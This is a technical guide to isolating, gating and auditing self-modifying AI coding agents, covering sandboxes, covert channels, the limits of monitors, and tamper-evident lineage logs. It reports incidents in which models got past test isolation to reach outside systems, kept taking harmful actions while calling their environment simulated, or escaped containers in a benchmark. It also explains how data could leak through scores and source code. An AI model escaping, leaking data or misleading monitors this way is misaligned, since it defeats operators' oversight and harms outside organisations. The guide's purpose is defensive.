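The start-up times come from different sources rather than one common test. Wang and Zheng timed Sandlock and ordinary Docker on a workstation, but they give approximate figures for bubblewrap, gVisor and rootless Docker and report no measurements for them. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up time in its own Docker tests to Docker itself. The 125 ms for Firecracker comes from AWS and applies to a minimal guest on a particular server. In jvns.ca's *Firecracker* (2021), full Ubuntu guests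 took 2–3 seconds to start.

Even the slowest of these start-up times hardly matters for testing candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run produced a candidate roughly every four hours. If a candidate attempts 60 tasks, each in a new virtual machine that takes three seconds to start, start-up adds three minutes in total. Wang and Zheng argue for fast start-up on a developer's workstation, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute.

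gVisor slows system calls, file access and networking, but not plain computation. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, estimates that gVisor adds 2–5 ms to each new network connection and 20–40% overhead to sequential file reads. Neither matters much for an agent that waits 500–3,000 ms for each model response. A large build could slow down more, because it reads and writes many files.

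The sources disagree about which barrier is strongest. *Tracekit Box* and *SideKernel* favour microVMs, but both describe products that use them. gVisor's developers, who also have a product to defend, argue that virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system more secure, because the supporting code on the host can have bugs. Either a microVM or gVisor is a better default than a plain container for unreviewed code. A system that trains its own weights has less choice, since AWS says its Firecracker microVMs do not support accelerators. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims support for graphics processors, but gVisor relays driver operations to the host, so the operator must also trust the host's drivers.

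Configuration can matter more than the choice of mechanism. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four agent runtimes, including NemoClaw. They found that several protections failed in practice and that secure operation took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. One setting to check is what happens when a protection is unavailable. NemoClaw silently skips Landlock on kernels without it and falls back on ordinary file permissions, while Sandlock refuses to start if the kernel lacks the features it requires. Refusing to start is safer for unattended candidates because an operator would notice it.

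### Why building is a separate risk

Building a candidate executes code, because package installers run scripts and build files can start any program the builder is allowed to run. A candidate can therefore do damage before the gate runs any tests. Even opening a project can run code from it. Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code, its coding agent, doing this before the user had agreed to trust the project, and changed it so that the agreement comes first.

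Builds need more than most tests do, including compilers, libraries and often a connection to a package registry. Caches make builds faster by keeping downloaded packages and compiled code for reuse. If candidates can write to a shared cache, destroying their environments does not remove everything they left. A faulty library that candidate 12 put in the cache could end up in candidate 13, and an auditor who read candidate 13's source would not find the fault. The operator can give each build an empty cache, which is slow, or a read-only one that a trusted process fills.

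Some hardened sandboxes avoid part of the problem by removing the build tools. NemoClaw's runtime image has no C or C++ compiler and no make, a program that runs build instructions. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) lists this among its recommended controls for agents that write and run their own code. A system that has to compile its next version cannot do so in such an image. A Python harness may not need a compiler, but its agent often needs one for test tasks, such as those in a benchmark that covers several programming languages. Removing compilers also does little to restrain an agent that can still run Python.

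The same recommendation says that the agent's configuration directory is immutable and that NemoClaw verifies it with a hash, a fingerprint of its contents. However, NVIDIA's hardening page lists that directory as writable by default, along with the agent's plugins and state. The two pages may describe different versions or settings. If the directory is writable, a self-modifying agent can edit part of itself, so operators should try writing to it in the sandbox they plan to run.

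One way to keep the compiler is to build offline from pinned dependencies. The operator fixes the exact version and digest of every library, downloads the libraries once and mounts them read-only, so the build needs no network. The system then can't adopt a new library until someone adds it, and the operator has to bring in security fixes by hand. The packages' own scripts still run, so the build still needs a disposable sandbox. According to Anthropic, pinning versions, verifying signatures and reviewing source address the risk from a dependency's code, but not the risk that text in the dependency will mislead the agent that reads it.

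The other way is to use a separate build service, which receives the candidate's source, builds it with full tools and returns only the finished program. NVIDIA describes a small version of this for its own images, with a builder stage that has the tools and a runtime stage that receives only the output. The test environment then needs no package downloads, and no compiler unless the test tasks require one. However, the operator has to run a second system and wait for it to return each build. Because the service executes code from every candidate, each build needs its own fresh environment, and the service belongs in the protected layer. The operator also has to establish that the returned program came from the submitted source.

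For a single operator with few candidates, building offline in a microVM is probably better than using a build service, because there is less to maintain. A build service makes more sense when many candidates share complex dependencies, or when only the build may access private packages.

### Settings that researchers and Anthropic have published

Liu and colleagues ran self-modification and evaluation for the Mendel Gödel Machine in isolated containers with read-only mounts of the host's file system and no network access. The mounts prevent damage to the host's files, but a candidate can still read whatever is mounted. The lack of network access limits where that information can go, but leaving private files unmounted would be safer. Liu and colleagues call for a new safety review before anyone gives such a system production access, external interfaces or writable storage outside the containers.

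Ganesan's settings for the Infinity Machine give every agent run and every scorer a fresh sandbox with a read-only root file system and no network access by default. The sandbox never contains the kernel's code, the scorers, the private test data or any credentials. Each run may last up to about an hour. Agents cannot publish anything, and Ganesan personally made every deposit, post and pull request that came from their work.

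In the autonomous mode, however, two phases have network access so that agents can read problem catalogues and research papers. An agent writes the scorer in one of these phases, so text from the web can influence the scorer even though the later search runs without a network.

The Infinity Machine uses Docker containers for local runs, and the Mendel Gödel Machine also relies on containers. Containers are reasonable for catching faulty edits in a research project, but they offer little protection if a candidate exploits a kernel bug.

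Anthropic's account describes three designs for products with many users. In the claude.ai chat service, its language model, Claude, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. Claude Code runs on the user's computer in an operating-system sandbox that allows reading, limits writing to the workspace and denies network access by default. Claude Cowork, for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder.

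Anthropic added the Claude Code sandbox because approvals were not working well. Users accepted about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The sandbox cut the requests by 84%. An operator who has a person approve every edit to a self-modifying system can expect similar fatigue, and could use a sandbox to save the reviewer's attention for permission changes.

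Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store. The virtual machine gets a token that has narrower permissions, lasts for one session, and can be cancelled without affecting the user's own access. Users can mount folders as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. A self-modifying system that needs some access to real files or accounts could use the same arrangement.

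Anthropic's Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, but any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. This is acceptable when the company has written and reviewed the loop, but in a self-modifying system the candidate may have rewritten it. The loop therefore has to stay inside the virtual machine, while a fixed supervisor outside handles failures.

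The virtual machine also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards instead, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Operators should therefore set up their logging before the first run. They should also prefer established isolation software to their own, because Anthropic reports that the standard components held up across its products, while flaws appeared in the parts it had built around them.

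### What a correctly configured sandbox achieves

A correctly configured sandbox is disposable and contains nothing valuable that the candidate can change. It has no lasting credentials and no network access beyond what the test requires, and something outside the candidate's control enforces the sandbox's limits. Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock's rules with ten simple cases, such as reading a forbidden file, connecting to an unlisted address and exceeding the memory limit, and all ten gave the intended result. An operator can run similar checks after every configuration change to catch mistakes, but passing them is little evidence that the sandbox would contain hostile code.

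NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* notes that some controls stay locked until a restart, while an operator can reload others during a run. Each reload belongs in the log, because the starting settings may not apply to the whole run.

Such a sandbox limits accidental damage to what the candidate can write to. If a candidate deletes every file it can, it loses its scratch directory and its own copy of the code, and the operator restarts from the image. The host's files survive because the candidate either cannot see them or cannot change them. Mounting a real working folder with write access puts that folder at risk, however strong the rest of the sandbox is.

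A time limit ends an endless loop, a memory limit stops a program that keeps requesting more, and a process limit stops one that keeps copying itself. With a limit of one hour and $4 per candidate, 80 candidates can use at most 80 hours and about $320, plus whatever the last model call in each run adds. These limits cover only the candidates' own runs, so building and grading need budgets too. How a limit is enforced also matters. Sandlock counts memory by intercepting system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code, but they recommend cgroups against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

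Ordinary faulty edits are common, and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced many broken candidates. A candidate that cannot start or has broken its own tools fails in its own environment, while the active version keeps running unchanged. The sandbox confines a fault, but detecting it depends on the tests at the gate. If the tests miss it, the operator activates a faulty version, which then runs with the live system's files, accounts and network access.

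## What a sandbox cannot contain

A sandbox has to let some output through, because operators run a candidate to get a patch, score or log back. Candidates also share resources, such as a processor or a language model, with other programs. Both the output and the sharing limit how well a sandbox can isolate a candidate, even when the operator has configured everything correctly.

### Any output can carry information

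Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. An operating system can stop the program from reading the customer's other files. It is much harder to stop the program from passing the data it is given to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves no evidence.

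Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a shared file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a program that alternates between heavy computation and idling changes the speed of other programs on the machine, and one of them can measure the change. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but a suitable encoding makes it reliable as long as the program has some effect on what the other can observe.

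In a self-modifying system, the channels that can leak the most data are usually legitimate ones, such as scores and source code, which stay open even when the network is off. Suppose a candidate can read private data and then receives a public score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places. There are 1,001 possible scores, so each score can carry about 10 bits, and 80 candidates could together leak about 800 bits, or 100 characters of plain text. The candidate's source code can carry far more, since a 10-kilobyte file holds 80,000 bits and the operator has to copy it out of the sandbox to use it.

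Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical because the program could then call no other program, including the operating system. His alternative, masking, lets the customer decide in advance what the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. An operator could, for instance, make every test last exactly one hour, however soon the candidate finishes. Lampson warned that enforcement might take a lot of resources and suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding option. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that operators could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones would slow the system unreasonably.

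Lampson also required a confined program to have no memory from one call to the next. A self-modifying system can't meet this condition, because its code is a form of memory. Whatever a candidate writes into its own source is available to every version that descends from it, even if the operator destroys each sandbox after use.

A candidate with access only to public code and public test tasks has little to leak, so keeping private files out of the sandbox is a better use of effort than trying to close every covert channel.

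### What a monitor can enforce

Operators often add a monitor, a program that watches each step a candidate takes and stops the candidate before it breaks a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows which rules such a monitor can enforce.

Schneider represents one run of a program as a sequence of steps σ, and the program as the set S of all its possible runs. A security policy P is a condition on that set. But a monitor sees only the run in progress, so it can enforce P only if P has the form

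P(S) = true exactly when p(σ) = true for every σ in S

where p judges a single run by itself. The monitor must also be able to detect a violation after finitely many steps, and it cannot wait to see whether later steps will put things right. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending a message after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows the run (send, read, compute) and stops the run (read, compute, send) just before the send.

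An information-flow property restricts what an observer can infer. Consider two programs that both read a secret bit and then print a bit:

| | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 |

Program B reveals the secret and program A does not, but when the secret is 0, both take the same steps and print the same output. A monitor watching that run can't tell them apart, because they behave differently only when the secret has another value.

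A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as no output after reading the secret, but that rule also blocks program A, which is harmless. Schneider notes that all monitors claimed to prevent information flow work this way, and that the approach can be taken to an absurd extreme, where a rule prevents every leak by permitting no runs at all.

The same distinction applies to more ordinary rules. "The agent answers within ten minutes" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. "The agent eventually answers" is not, because an agent that has not answered yet might still do so. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues add that a monitor can observe some actions without being able to prevent them. For example, a monitor that receives only a copy of the network traffic cannot block any message, so it can only alert the operator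 to a violation.

### Why no gate can judge every program correctly

Schneider's result does not cover tools that examine a program's code before it runs and can analyse runs that have not happened. But those tools are subject to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

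Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human. Their argument has five steps:

1. To contain a system is to block its program R on input D whenever running it would harm people, and to allow it otherwise.
2. This requires a procedure Harm(R, D) that always finishes and always gives the right answer.
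3. Suppose such a procedure exists. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I, which is harmless in itself, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes on I. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.
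5. A superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, so nobody can compute the answer for it in general.

The mathematics in steps 3 and 4 is standard, and the disagreement is about the other steps. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (CSER, 2021), from a research centre on existential risk, points out that engineers need to judge particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Engineers can write a program to be easy to check, and they could in principle build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

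The second half of that reply doesn't help much here, because a coding agent with a shell runs whatever programs it writes. Step 1 is the weaker premise. It requires the operator to allow every harmless program, but a gate can instead accept only candidates that someone has shown to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best case is a small but positive error rate, but their theorem is consistent with a gate whose only errors are refusals of harmless candidates.

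The drawback is that the gate refuses many edits. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A gate can still establish that an edit leaves every protected file unchanged, as Ganesan's does by comparing the files. With more work, someone might prove that a harness sends all its network requests through one function, whatever text the language model produces. Nobody can currently prove that an agent with a shell will do nothing harmful, because that depends on what the model writes. An operator who required that proof would have to reject every candidate, as well as the version already running.

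Most operators will therefore want proofs or exact checks for a few properties at the boundary, and will rely on isolation and tests for everything else. The theorem does not limit isolation, because a program with no network connection cannot send a message, whether or not anyone could have predicted it would try. Step 3 depends on isolation, since it assumes that running T in isolation harms nobody.

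### Paths through a working sandbox

Sandboxes with separate file systems can still share a package cache, a proxy, a scorer or an account with a model provider. Lampson's rule was that anything a confined program calls must be confined too or trusted not to leak. An operator can apply it by checking, for each service, whether one candidate can change what another gets back. A search index that stores queries fails this test, and so does a writable error log that later candidates can read. Even a shared limit on model calls fails in a small way, because a candidate can use refused calls to estimate how much the others are using.

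State that persists between runs can also carry an attack from one sandbox to the next. Anthropic warns that agents increasingly keep memory, project folders and task state between sessions, and that malicious instructions placed in any of these load again whenever the agent starts. Destroying the sandbox doesn't remove those instructions if the harness loads its memory from a store outside the sandbox.

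Permitted connections are harder to deal with because the system needs them. In one case that outsiders reported to Anthropic, private files left Claude Cowork's virtual machine through a domain that its network rules allowed, even though the isolation worked as configured. Anthropic had treated its list of permitted domains as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as granting access to every function at that address. It has since made the proxy check each request's session as well as its destination. In an internal exercise, an employee pasted in a deceptive prompt that led Claude Code to send credentials out in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user and the model's own safeguards had nothing unusual to detect.

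A self-modifying system usually has at least one such connection, the channel to its language model. Whoever runs the model receives everything the harness puts into a prompt. If that is another company, a candidate that adds more files to its prompts also discloses more data, and a network log that records only destinations will not show the change.

### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

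Misconfiguration has produced the best-documented failures so far. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests meant to have no internet access. The models were not modifying themselves, but the tests used the same kind of environment operators would use for candidates.

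Irregular, the testing lab, built the environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left an internet connection open. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every network path beforehand or monitoring the logs during the runs would have revealed the problem sooner.

Anthropic began reviewing its existing logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped an isolated test and reached the company Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and by the next day had found all three incidents, which involved six runs, the earliest from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the incidents.

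In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude. The wider search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. US Representative Casar's office had criticised Anthropic because the April incident went undetected for roughly three months, and the January incident went undetected for about seven.

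Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, mainly because the models had repeatedly called what they saw a simulation. In its later assessment, it withdrew the strong claims about what the models believed and concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Both findings give operators reason to check network isolation, because an unchecked setting is more dangerous when a model tends to explain away signs that it is on the real internet.

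Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When the company examined its recent internal tests, it found several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

### Broken isolation and granted access

The operators had made different mistakes, and in one case had opened the connection on purpose, but news reports tend to describe all such cases as escapes.

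| Case | Intended network access | How the effects got out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests | None | A connection left open by mistake |
| Claude Cowork | Listed domains | A permitted domain that offered more functions than Anthropic had considered |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Live internet | Access that the researchers had granted |
| OpenAI's test | None | A previously unknown software flaw |

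The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet after researchers enabled network access, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The institute said the model did not escape its sandbox and reported finding no resulting harm outside it.

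That statement can be accurate and still describe a failure of containment, because the model's effects went beyond what the researchers had authorised. Stronger isolation software would not have prevented this, nor would it have closed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. Of the four cases, only OpenAI's involved a flaw in the isolation itself, so an operator who responds to every incident by buying a stronger sandbox will often leave the cause unfixed.

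### Measured rates of container escape

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks that measure how well models can break out of a container when told to. In each task, the model runs in a container with one known weakness, such as an unsafe setting or an unpatched kernel, and must retrieve a file from outside. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still isolated from the real host.

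With five attempts per task, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. Nearly all the large models did well on the easiest tasks, which experts thought would take a security professional under half an hour. On tasks of middle difficulty, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs. No model solved any task in the two hardest groups.

This changed within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. Marchand and colleagues allowed it up to 100 million tokens (units of text) per run, compared with 2.5 million for the earlier models. Some of the gain may come from this higher limit, since they had already found that success rose steadily with the number of tokens. A test with a low limit can therefore miss an ability that a model would show in a longer run. And because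 one model has now solved every task, the benchmark can't measure how much further later models have advanced.

The rates measure ability under favourable conditions. Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses, told the models to escape and left out the monitoring that a real operator might have. The rates therefore do not estimate how likely an ordinary candidate is to break out of a well-configured container. They also do not show that a virtual machine would contain one, because the researchers excluded attacks on the virtual machine software. They do support the advice of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the paper cites, to treat virtual machine isolation as a minimum and run containers inside it.

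While the test environment was being developed, models reached the goal by four routes that the researchers had not intended, and the researchers had to fix each one. They were specialists building a sandbox solely to test escapes, so an operator with less experience should expect to have left some unintended routes open too.

Even a low escape rate also adds up over a long search. Suppose, for illustration, that each run independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape. A search that tests 80 candidates on 60 tasks each makes 4,800 runs, so the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.9999^4800, or about 38%.

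### The successor that leaves by design

The limits described so far also apply to other untrusted programs. Self-modification adds another, because candidates are tested in order to be activated. A candidate that passes the gate leaves the test sandbox with the operator's approval and takes over the live system's access. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) says that AI systems doing research at large AI companies have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. It also says that no disclosed system yet designs its own successors.

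The gate's evidence comes from the sandbox, which is safe because it differs from the live system. Those differences can hide faults even when the sandbox fully contains the candidate. Suppose a candidate adds a function that repeats a failed web request until it succeeds. With the network off, the tests replace the web with a stored page that always loads, so the function never repeats a request. In live use, the function could send a slow website thousands of requests an hour.

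An operator also can't count on the model to notice such a fault while writing the edit. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes RedCode, a benchmark with over 4,000 test cases and results for 19 language models. Agents were more likely to reject risky operating-system actions than code with subtle bugs.

The same gap between tests and use appeared in Anthropic's incidents, even though the company tests extensively. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic says it had never tried a security exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and also mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The real incidents combined these conditions by accident. Each also involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, while the runs in Ganesan's Infinity Machine, for example, end after about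 one hour.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one. A sandbox's lack of realism can affect the behaviour being tested.

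A single good run is weak evidence too. In one of the real incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. A gate based only on the original run would have recorded that the model stops in this situation.

Activating a new version in stages reduces the gap between the sandbox and real use. An operator could first let the version read a mail account, then let it write to test addresses, and only later let it send real messages, with a daily cap. Each stage provides evidence about conditions that the sandbox lacked. If the system changes itself again before the stages are complete, the process has to start over, so an operator who wants a week of evidence on each version cannot activate a new one every four hours.

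### Signs an operator can check

Simple tests of the sandbox's rules, like Wang and Zheng's, should come before the first run. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The partners should confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often start looking outside the task's scope. Anthropic also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access", since an instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong.

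During the runs, the clearest sign is unexpected network traffic. The host should record every connection, and for most candidates the only destination should be the model channel. The operator can compare the host's record with the harness's record of tool calls. A connection with no matching call means that something in the sandbox is communicating outside the harness, or that the harness has stopped recording properly. The amount of data also matters. If a candidate's prompts are suddenly ten times as long as its parent's, someone should read them.

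An operator can find unexpected shared state by putting a different random string in each sandbox and searching for each string outside its own sandbox. If candidate 13's files or prompts contain the string from candidate 12's sandbox, the two share a cache, a service or a memory store that the operator has overlooked. A descendant may legitimately inherit text from its parent's source code, so the string should go in a file that candidates have no reason to copy. Anthropic used a similar marker after staff discussed a malicious prompt in an internal chat that some of its agents could read.

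In the longer runs of SandboxEscapeBench, models often crashed the sandbox while trying to break out of it, including in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs and 47–65% of the failed runs of three other models. Marchand and colleagues assume that a crash in real use would attract attention. That is doubtful in a self-modifying system, where broken candidates are common and a supervisor may restart a failed sandbox automatically. A crash of the virtual machine, or of several sandboxes on one host, is more suspicious than a candidate that fails to start.

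A model's account of its actions is a poor basis for any of these checks. Anthropic tested monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact and found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour. When any of these signs appears, the operator should stop new runs and preserve the sandbox, since the usual clean-up would destroy the evidence.

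## Recording lineage so that later changes to the record show

When an operator preserves a suspicious sandbox, the lineage record should show which version was running in it, what that version descended from and who let it run. An intruder, the system itself or an embarrassed operator might later try to change that record. Cryptographic methods let anyone who kept a short piece of earlier evidence, as little as 32 bytes, detect such a change, though they can't prevent it.

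### What each entry should hold

The log needs an entry for every candidate, detailed enough for an auditor to reconstruct what the candidate was and why the gate treated it as it did.

| Field | What to store | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Hash of the parent's entry | To find every version that inherited a fault |
| Exact change | The edited lines and a hash of the complete source | To review the edit itself instead of the system's description of it |
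| Model | Version, settings and, for a local model, a hash of the weights | To tell a harness change from a model change |
| Prompts | Full text, including tool descriptions | To spot new behaviour that came from rewording |
| Memory | Hash of a snapshot from before the run | To rerun the candidate under the same conditions |
| Build inputs | Digests of the base image and libraries, and the build command | To build the same program again |
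| Test results | Result for each task, with the scorer's version | To rescore if the scorer turns out to be wrong |
| Gate decision | Accept, reject or hold, and the rule behind it | To find exceptions |
| Approver | Signature of the person or program responsible | To establish who authorised the version |
| Time | Start and end of each step, from a clock outside the sandbox | To match the entry with other logs |

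Published designs each cover part of this list. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) requires a fixed commit, the command that ran, the lineage fields and a hash of the resulting trace. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a record that keeps the results of independent checks verbatim and links each decision to its inputs. *Autogenesis* (2026) gives prompts, agents, tools, environments and memory their own version histories, so a change to any of them produces a new version. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that 153 of 435 works dealt with provenance, but most of these logged events without tracking what was derived from what, although deletion and rollback require that tracking.

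The model field is hard to fill in when another company hosts the model. The operator may get only a name, and the company could change the weights without changing the name. Running a fixed set of test prompts with every candidate can reveal such a change, though it won't identify the new weights.

Memory is also awkward because it may contain private messages that the operator later has to delete. The log's hashes therefore usually cover a hash of the content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase the content without invalidating the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation service for agents that stores the encrypted content alongside each entry, clears it when the retention period ends and records the erasure as a new entry. The operator still has to keep any content that a rollback might need, because nobody can restore a memory from its hash.

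A single candidate may also make thousands of tool calls. These belong in a separate action log, and the lineage entry can hold a hash of that whole log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives each action eight fields: the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, and the sources of the context, the code and the delegated authority. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid logging it. Operators who are allowed to keep the reasoning probably should, since Anthropic relied on full transcripts to reassess its own incidents.

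### Rejections and rollbacks

Rejected candidates provide much of the evidence about what the system tries to do and whether the gate works, but they are easy to leave out of the record because nothing descends from them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive omits them. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* reports 383 rejections based on replayed cases. In 211 of them, or 55%, the change fixed the failure that had prompted it but made protected behaviour worse. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211. This count could not have been calculated from a log of accepted changes, and the true number of such conflicts may be higher because each round checked at most two protected cases.

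Designs differ on whether to log refusals. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system in which agents send proposals to a central decision-maker, which writes exactly one log entry per decision and gives the reason for each refusal. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions on a personal computer. PunkGo refuses actions outside an agent's permissions but by default does not log the refusals. Zhang acknowledges that security logs usually include failed attempts and offers this as an optional extension. Logging refusals should be standard for a self-modifying system, because repeated attempts to edit the gate are a warning sign even if they all fail.

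A rollback needs a new entry too. If an operator returns from version 6 to version 2 by simply marking version 2 as current, the record will later look as if version 2 had been running all along. *MMLA* (2026), a design that versions an agent's memory and policy separately, creates a new version for every restoration, even when the content exactly matches an earlier version. It labels the link to the new version "reset", "swap" or "rollback" and keeps the entries for the abandoned versions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls for quarantining the faulty version and capturing its lineage before deleting anything, so that the repair does not destroy the evidence.

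### Why version control is not enough

Most operators already use Git, the standard version-control program, which stores each commit's exact change, parent, author and date. Git computes a commit's ID from its content and its parent's ID, so different histories have different IDs.

The owner of a Git repository can replace an old commit with an edited one. Git then gives new IDs to that commit and to every rebuilt commit after it, and the owner can point the branch at the new series. Anyone who copies the repository afterwards gets a consistent history with no sign of the old one. The person making a commit can also set its author name and date. A hosting service can block replacement on chosen branches, but an administrator can usually turn the block off.

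Git also has no natural place to record a failed build, a refusal by the gate or a change of model. It still works well for storing source code, as long as the lineage log includes the commit IDs and somebody outside the operator's control keeps evidence of the log.

### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function H turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. SHA-256, the function most of these systems use, produces a 32-byte hash. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which presents an AI research assistant, explains that a file's hash changes if even one character of the file changes. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that share a SHA-256 hash.

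Logging programs must write a given entry as the same bytes every time. If one program puts the parent field before the time field and another puts it after, the hashes will differ even though nobody changed the entry. Flight Recorder therefore uses a binary format with fixed rules for ordering fields and writing numbers.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash. *aiAuthZ* uses the rule

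h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ i ‖ e(i))

where e(i) is the content of entry i and ‖ means joining the data end to end. If somebody edits entry 3, then h(3) no longer matches, and neither does any hash computed from it. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first mismatch. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used linked hashes to time-stamp documents.

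Chains have two weaknesses. No later entry exists to reveal a change to the last one. Proving that an early entry belongs to a long log also takes a lot of data, because an auditor who holds only the final hash needs that entry and data from every entry after it.

### Eight versions in a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification from the body that sets internet standards, describes it as a binary tree in which each node above the bottom row is a hash of its children. PunkGo uses the formulas

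L(i) = H(0 ‖ e(i)) for each entry

N = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right) for each pair

The leading 0 or 1 is a single byte that keeps anyone from presenting a pair of hashes as if it were an entry.

For example, a log might have one entry for each of eight versions, v0 to v7. One line of descent runs v0–v1–v2–v3–v5–v6, and another branches off at v2 and runs v2–v4–v7. The tree arranges the entries in the order they were logged, and the parent fields record the lines of descent.

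```
                      R
             /                 \
         N0123                 N4567
        /     \               /     \
      N01     N23           N45     N67
     /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
    L0  L1  L2  L3        L4  L5  L6  L7
    v0  v1  v2  v3        v4  v5  v6  v7
```

Suppose v3's entry gives a held-out score of 0.58, and someone later changes it to 0.68. This changes L3, and the change passes up the tree:

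N23 = H(1 ‖ L2 ‖ L3)

N0123 = H(1 ‖ N01 ‖ N23)

R = H(1 ‖ N0123 ‖ N4567)

The root R therefore changes, although only one digit of one entry was edited. If the parent fields contain only version names, the seven other leaves stay the same, as do N01, N45, N67 and N4567. If the parent fields contain hashes of the parents' entries, as in the table above, v5's parent field no longer matches any entry. Someone hiding the edit would have to rewrite v5 and then v6, but not v4 or v7, which descend from v2.

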